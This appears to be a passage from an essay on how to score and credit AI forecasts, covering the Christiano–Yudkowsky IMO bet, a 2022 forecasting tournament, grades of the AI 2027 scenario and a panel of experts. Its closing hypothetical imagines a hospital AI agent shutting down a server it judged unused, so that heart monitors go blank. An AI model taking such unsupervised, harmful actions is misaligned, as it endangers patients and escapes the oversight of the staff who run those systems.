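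Christiano and Yudkowsky had agreed how to treat near misses. Christiano wrote that a silver or bronze would earn Yudkowsky nothing, because he himself thought those medals much more likely than gold, at perhaps 20%. In July 2024 Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points, one short of gold. Without this agreement, the two men's supporters could have spent a year arguing about that one point.

Christiano had also given less than a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those contests. Under his rule for choosing that problem, it was problem 3 in 2024, because problem 3 was about combinatorics (counting and arranging things) and problem 6 was about algebra. Google DeepMind didn't solve problem 3 that year, though it did solve problem 6, which only five contestants managed. In 2025 neither company solved problem 6. So Christiano was right about this one. That earns him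 no credit against Yudkowsky, who gave no number, but it belongs on his record alongside the miss.

The terms still left the deadline unclear. On the market's page, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano explained that people were confused about whether the deadline was the end of 2025 or the start of that summer's contest. If an AI had first reached gold standard in October 2025, both sides could have claimed to be right. Christiano's post also names no judge, whereas *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a similar bet for money in which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz would settle any dispute.

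Taken literally, the one bit from the bet means that an observer who had trusted Christiano and Yudkowsky equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much. Christiano first wrote this in the post, then moved it to a footnote when a reader objected that it was far too strong. He agreed that neither he nor Yudkowsky had thought very carefully about the question they bet on, and that the bet compared a few hours' thinking on each side more than it compared their whole views of AI.

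Luck also affected the result, since the same AI could easily have earned a different medal on a different set of problems. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any it had solved.

The amount of credit also depends on whom a forecaster is compared with. In a large 2022 forecasting tournament, experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of a gold by then, about the same as Christiano. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, gave it 2.3%. Christiano scored one bit worse than Yudkowsky but would have scored about 1.8 bits better than the superforecasters. A reader who commented "30%" under Christiano's post, based only on intuition, scored 0.9 bits better than Yudkowsky.

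### Easy questions and important ones

Scoring favours predictions that are easy to score, and a prediction about a maths contest is much easier to score than one about the end of the world. Yudkowsky and Christiano ran into this problem when they looked for claims that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he could also make some surprising predictions. Christiano wrote that they found no clean disagreement that would resolve "before the end of days".

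Yudkowsky had suggested three things that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own: ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, a company spending $10 trillion to train a single AI model, and the world economy doubling in four years or less at some point before the world ends. Christiano didn't expect many such programmers, or that much spending before the dangerous period had already begun. He was willing to bet on fast growth, but Yudkowsky could hardly win that bet until the end of the world was close, which made it unattractive.

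A partial remedy is to state in advance how much the answer to an easy question should change our view of an important one. Christiano did this unusually well. He wrote that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. He also listed topics it would give him little evidence about, such as deep facts about intelligence and whether progress is smooth in fields where many people are already working. Neither list included the chance that AI kills everyone. Yudkowsky's win is therefore evidence about his judgement of AI progress, and anyone who wants to use it as evidence about the risk of extinction has to explain how the two are connected.

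Some useful warnings, such as Claudio Borio's undated passage about firms running short of funding, will never produce a number. A fair record should include explanations like this, judged on whether things happened in the way described, but should not assign them points.

Christiano has since become much more alarmed. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November 2026 he said AI might take over within six to twelve months and called for a pause. This is a new, dated warning that needs its own entry. It doesn't replace his earlier estimate of 8%, and nobody can score it without a probability.

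### What the 2022 tournament found

The forecasters who gave AI so little chance of a gold medal were taking part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It ran from June to October 2022 and brought together superforecasters and experts on the various risks, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The institute organised it to find out whether people who are good at forecasting the next few years hold different views about human extinction. If they did, short-term questions could help settle who is right about the gravest risks.

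Of its 172 questions, 38 have now come due. The institute published the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*. On four tests of AI, the two groups gave these probabilities to what actually happened:

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts | Credit to the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition maths problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 1.2 bits |
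| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 1.8 bits |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 1.1 bits |
| Gold at the IMO by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 1.9 bits |
| Average probability | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The credit adds up to six bits, which would favour the experts by about 65 to 1 if the four results were independent. They clearly weren't, because anyone who expected language models to improve quickly would have done well on all four. The experts may therefore have received credit four times for one correct expectation.

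Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Individual members of both groups did worse than two mechanical rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Such rules do well on rare events that don't happen and quantities that move slowly, which many of the questions were about. A forecaster who can't beat these rules deserves little credit for foresight, so any comparison of forecasters should include the rules.

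The institute found no relation between short-term accuracy and beliefs about extinction. It sorted participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their views on various risks up to 2100. All the correlations were close to zero. In 2022 the median expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The experts were later better at forecasting AI progress, but the tournament doesn't support the inference that they are also right about extinction. It doesn't refute it either, because only a few of the 38 questions were about AI, and accuracy on a question such as the price of hydrogen is weak evidence of how well someone understands misaligned AI. The next large batch of questions comes due in 2030.

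### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is harder to score because it is a story. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote that their goal was "predictive accuracy", but a scenario with hundreds of details is bound to be wrong somewhere, and they did not give each detail a probability. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, has therefore graded it by measuring the pace of real AI progress as a percentage of the pace in the scenario.

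AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) estimated that progress on numerical measures was roughly 65% as fast as the AI 2027 scenario had predicted, and judged most of the other predictions to be on schedule. The scenario predicted that scores on a test of fixing real software bugs would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's yearly revenue rate reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. The scenario put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the project thought the real lead was two months at most.

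The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, so the project averaged within each category first. Counting all 15 equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The project had a sensible reason for choosing the method with the lower result, but the gap is large enough that forecasters should choose the method when they publish a scenario.

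A mistake in the original publication caused a different problem. The graph predicting the length of coding task that AI could complete reliably didn't match the authors' model. Actual progress was 104% as fast as the model implied, but only 66% as fast as the graph showed. The corrected path is more useful for understanding AI, but credit should be based on the published graph, since that is what readers saw in 2025.

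In August 2026 the project raised its estimate to 70–90%. But AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that it had dropped some older predictions from the count, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, where the scenario had done badly. This is reasonable for measuring how fast AI is moving now, which is the authors' main aim. A record kept for credit has to retain those misses, though, and some of the apparent improvement may come from leaving them out. The project did report a new miss. In the scenario, the Chinese government brings the country's AI projects together in mid-2026, and the authors had seen no sign of this.

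The picture changed again in November. METR, an independent evaluation group, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because AI was helping with the research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that this put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the scenario. The estimate also counted against their own newer model. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version had put the probability of such a speed-up below 4%.

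So the same event made their April 2025 forecast a success and their August 2026 forecast a bad miss. Their dates moved later during 2025 and then earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) announced in April 2026 that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for when a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November they all thought AI would probably be able to replace a company's human researchers in 2027. Changing a forecast as evidence comes in is good practice, but admirers will quote the original scenario if 2027 proves right and the later dates if it proves wrong. Scoring every published version, weighted by how long it stood, would prevent this selective quoting from deciding who gets credit.

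The scenario was also faster than the authors' central forecast. They have since added a note that 2027 was the single most likely year when they published, and that their medians were somewhat later. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander suggested reading it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, with about a one in five chance of things moving at least that quickly. Progress at 65% or 75% of the scenario's pace is therefore close to what the authors expected. If AI does keep up with the scenario, they should get credit for having said 20% when others said much less, which would be worth 3.3 bits against a sceptic who said 2%.

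Other people's grades have been less systematic. One reader of the February grading would have guessed 75–80%. Another felt that reality had been slower, and gave only a B or B minus to the prediction that companies would update their models "frequently", because the authors had never defined the word. A better comparison comes from a survey in which people forecast AI progress for 2025, which Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses. Its respondents expected a score of 88% on the software test by the end of the year, against an actual 81%, and they underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half. The scenario's authors were thus in good company when they expected too much of the software test. (The AI Futures Project helped to write the analysis, so it isn't an outside check.)

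Two other scorecards show useful practices. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a well-known 2024 essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027. It rates three major predictions as on track and one as clearly wrong, leaves four undecided, and states in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has published the results of all 69 of its forecasts from 2018 to 2025, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is a success rate of 48%, or 57% if partial hits count as half. But the forecasts had no probabilities, so readers can't tell whether 48% is good, which depends on how bold the predictions were.

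Keeping every miss on the record favors people who predict nothing, because they are never wrong. Anthropic has said it expects extremely capable AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* gives this about a 6% chance on its own definition, but still argues that Anthropic deserves some credit for making a prediction at all, and calls for a more precise one with intermediate steps. A simple way to avoid rewarding silence is to score everyone against the average forecast of the time, and to treat silent people as if they had given that forecast. They then score zero, and anyone who makes a better forecast than the average scores higher.

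### A standing panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now collects such averages. In June 2025 it started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which is due to run for three years. Every month it surveys more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy specialists, as well as 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports that the panellists wrote 1.7 million words explaining their forecasts in the first three rounds. These explanations should help with hindsight bias, since anyone can later check why a person expected something.

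Many of the questions are mundane. For example, the median expert expects self-driving cars to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, up from 0.27% in late 2024, while the public expects 12%. Different kinds of experts gave similar forecasts. Of 408 comparisons between their groups, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, about as many as chance would produce.

A mistake in the institute's first report shows how much the exact wording of a question matters. The institute had described rapid, moderate and slow scenarios for AI, and asked experts what share of the panel would say in December 2030 that the world most resembled each one. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. It corrected the report after a reader objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability,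 just as a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean a 55% chance of winning. If nobody had noticed until 2031, people would have scored the experts on a forecast they had never made.

Ajeya Cotra also had trouble with wording. She had predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026, and by the summer she assumed she had been wrong. When she scored herself in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she found the case more ambiguous than she had thought.

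The panel and the *AI 2027* team now disagree so much that the next few years should be informative. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's spring 2026 forecasts of when AI would outperform very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. In November, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. The panel answered before METR published its estimate, and the definitions differ, but the difference in definitions could not explain a gap of twenty years.

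### Judging the warner before the event

Officials often have to decide whom to listen to before any scores are available. Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy, two former White House national security officials, proposed a way to do this in *Warnings* (2017). They call someone whose correct warning is ignored a Cassandra, after the Trojan princess in Greek myth. They derived a checklist, called the Cassandra coefficient, from seven disasters that somebody had foreseen, including Hurricane Katrina, the Fukushima nuclear accident and the 2008 recession.

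The checklist's four parts cover the warning, the decision-makers, the warner, and the critics. For example, people may dismiss a warning because nothing like the predicted event has happened before. Decision-makers may each think the problem is somebody else's job. The warners in their cases were typically proven experts who were driven by data, anxious, and sometimes hard to like. Critics may have a professional stake in the warning being wrong or may refuse to speak until they are certain.

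Clarke and Eddy then applied their ideas to seven people who were giving warnings at the time, with Yudkowsky as their example for AI. They presented him as a possible Cassandra, without declaring him right. His case fits much of the pattern, since no machine has ever taken over the world, the idea sounds outlandish, and in 2017 nobody was responsible for dealing with the risk. It fits less well on proven expertise, because he is largely self-taught.

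Their method has the same flaw as Bezemer's, because they studied only people who had been right. Without a comparison group of anxious experts who predicted disasters that never came, they couldn't tell whether an anxious expert is more likely to be right than a calm one. Many items on the list also explain why people ignore a warning but don't help us judge whether it is true. For example, false prophecies of the end of the world have also been unprecedented and outlandish.

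For the 2008 recession, for example, they picked Meredith Whitney, a bank analyst who warned in October 2007 that Citigroup would have to cut its dividend. Whitney isn't on Bezemer's list, the Revere shortlist or David Warsh's list. The warning was brave and correct, but it came more than two months after the panic had begun. In late 2010 Whitney also warned of 50 to 100 sizeable defaults by American cities and other local bodies, worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and nothing on that scale followed. Whitney had the same expertise and temperament both times, but only the first warning was right.

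The checklist is more useful for deciding which warnings to investigate. It doesn't require a track record, and officials can use it to check whether they are rejecting a warning for a bad reason. In 2017 it would have given them reason to examine Yudkowsky's argument, but no way to determine whether to believe it.

### Warnings meant to change what happens

People who give warnings usually want somebody to act, and may care little about how their forecasts are scored. An engineer who thinks a bridge has a 10% chance of collapsing this year should urge the city to close it, even though it will probably stand. If the city refuses and the bridge stands, it would be unfair to record that the engineer predicted a collapse. The record should therefore list the probability and the recommended action separately, and only the probability should be scored for accuracy.

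Some people who warn about AI risk won't want to publish a figure like 10%, because they fear the public will take it to mean "probably fine". They could leave the figure with the judge in a sealed envelope. Those who refuse to give any number can still get credit for their explanation, but not for accuracy.

A successful warning is harder to credit, because it prevents the event that would have proved it right. The AI Futures Project addressed this in August 2026 by announcing that its forecasts assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. Lifland and colleagues forecast AI researchers for 2027 assuming "no substantial deliberate slowdown", and they call for such a slowdown in the same post. If governments slow AI development in response, the forecast becomes void. This is fair, because a pause shouldn't make the forecast count as either right or wrong.

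A forecaster whose warning assumes no slowdown can later excuse a miss by calling almost any delay a slowdown. Wynne Godley's team attached similar conditions to its forecasts, and people cited or ignored them as it suited their argument. So a forecaster should list in advance the actions that would void the forecast, and say what evidence would then show that the danger had been real. That evidence could be failures in computers that nobody repaired for the year 2000, or the results of rerunning an AI model without its safeguard. If it turns up, the people who prevented the harm should get credit, even though nobody can score the original forecast.

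### One warning from start to finish

Suppose an engineer called Lind writes in January 2027: "If hospitals let AI agents change their computer systems unsupervised, the agents will end up switching off something that patients need." Nobody could score this warning as written, because Lind gives no deadline and doesn't specify what counts as something patients need.

Lind and a judge from a hospital safety institute agree on terms for judging the forecast. It applies only if one of the country's 20 largest hospital groups gives AI agents this permission by the end of 2027. The judge will then watch that group for twelve months. An agent's change counts as a serious incident if it interrupts a patient's care, and as a near miss if it disables medical equipment but staff restore the equipment in time. The forecast is void if a new law bans unsupervised changes during the period.

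Lind gives the condition a 60% chance. If it is met, Lind expects a serious incident with 30% probability, a near miss with 30%, and neither with 40%. On the same day a panel of hospital computing specialists gives the condition 50%, and then 10%, 20% and 70%. Multiplying the probabilities gives a complete table of what each side expects and what Lind stands to gain or lose:

| Outcome | Lind | Panel | Credit to Lind |
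|---|---|---|---|
| Condition not met | 40% | 50% | −0.32 bits |
| Condition met, no incident | 24% | 35% | −0.54 bits |
| Condition met, near miss | 18% | 10% | +0.85 bits |
| Condition met, serious incident | 18% | 5% | +1.85 bits |

Nobody will have to argue about what a near miss is worth, because it has its own probability.

In September 2027 a hospital group gives its agents the permission. Lind had thought this slightly more likely than the panel did, and earns log₂(60 ÷ 50) = 0.26 bits. The next spring an agent shuts down a server that it has classed as unused, and the heart monitors on one ward go blank. A nurse notices at once, and staff restart the server before any patient's care suffers. The judge rules this a near miss, which earns Lind another log₂(30 ÷ 20) = 0.58 bits, for a total of 0.85 after rounding. Logarithmic scores for the two parts always add up to the score for the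 whole forecast, so splitting it doesn't change Lind's total. The split shows that most of the credit comes from understanding the agents rather than from predicting what hospitals would do.

Lind's article also claimed that agents like these have a 10% chance of one day causing a disaster that kills thousands of people, while the panel had said 1%. Before the year began, both sides agreed that a near miss would be one and a half times as likely in a world heading for such a disaster as in one that wasn't. The near miss should therefore raise the panel's estimate from 1% to about 1.5%, and Lind's from 10% to about 14%. They still disagree about the disaster almost as much as before.

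Three years before Lind's forecast, a nurse described in a newsletter how it could happen, but gave no date or probability. A television presenter later made the idea famous. The nurse gets credit for the idea, Lind for the forecast, and the presenter for getting hospitals to pay attention.

Lind had registered two other warnings that January, about banks and power stations. Lind and the panel each gave these the same probabilities they had given the hospital warning. No bank met the condition, which lowered Lind's credit by 0.32 bits. A power company did meet it but nothing went wrong, which lowered Lind's credit by another 0.54 bits. Lind's total for all three warnings is −0.02 bits, about the same as the panel's performance. A magazine profile that covered only the heart monitors could be accurate in every detail and still lead readers to think Lind had seen what the specialists missed.
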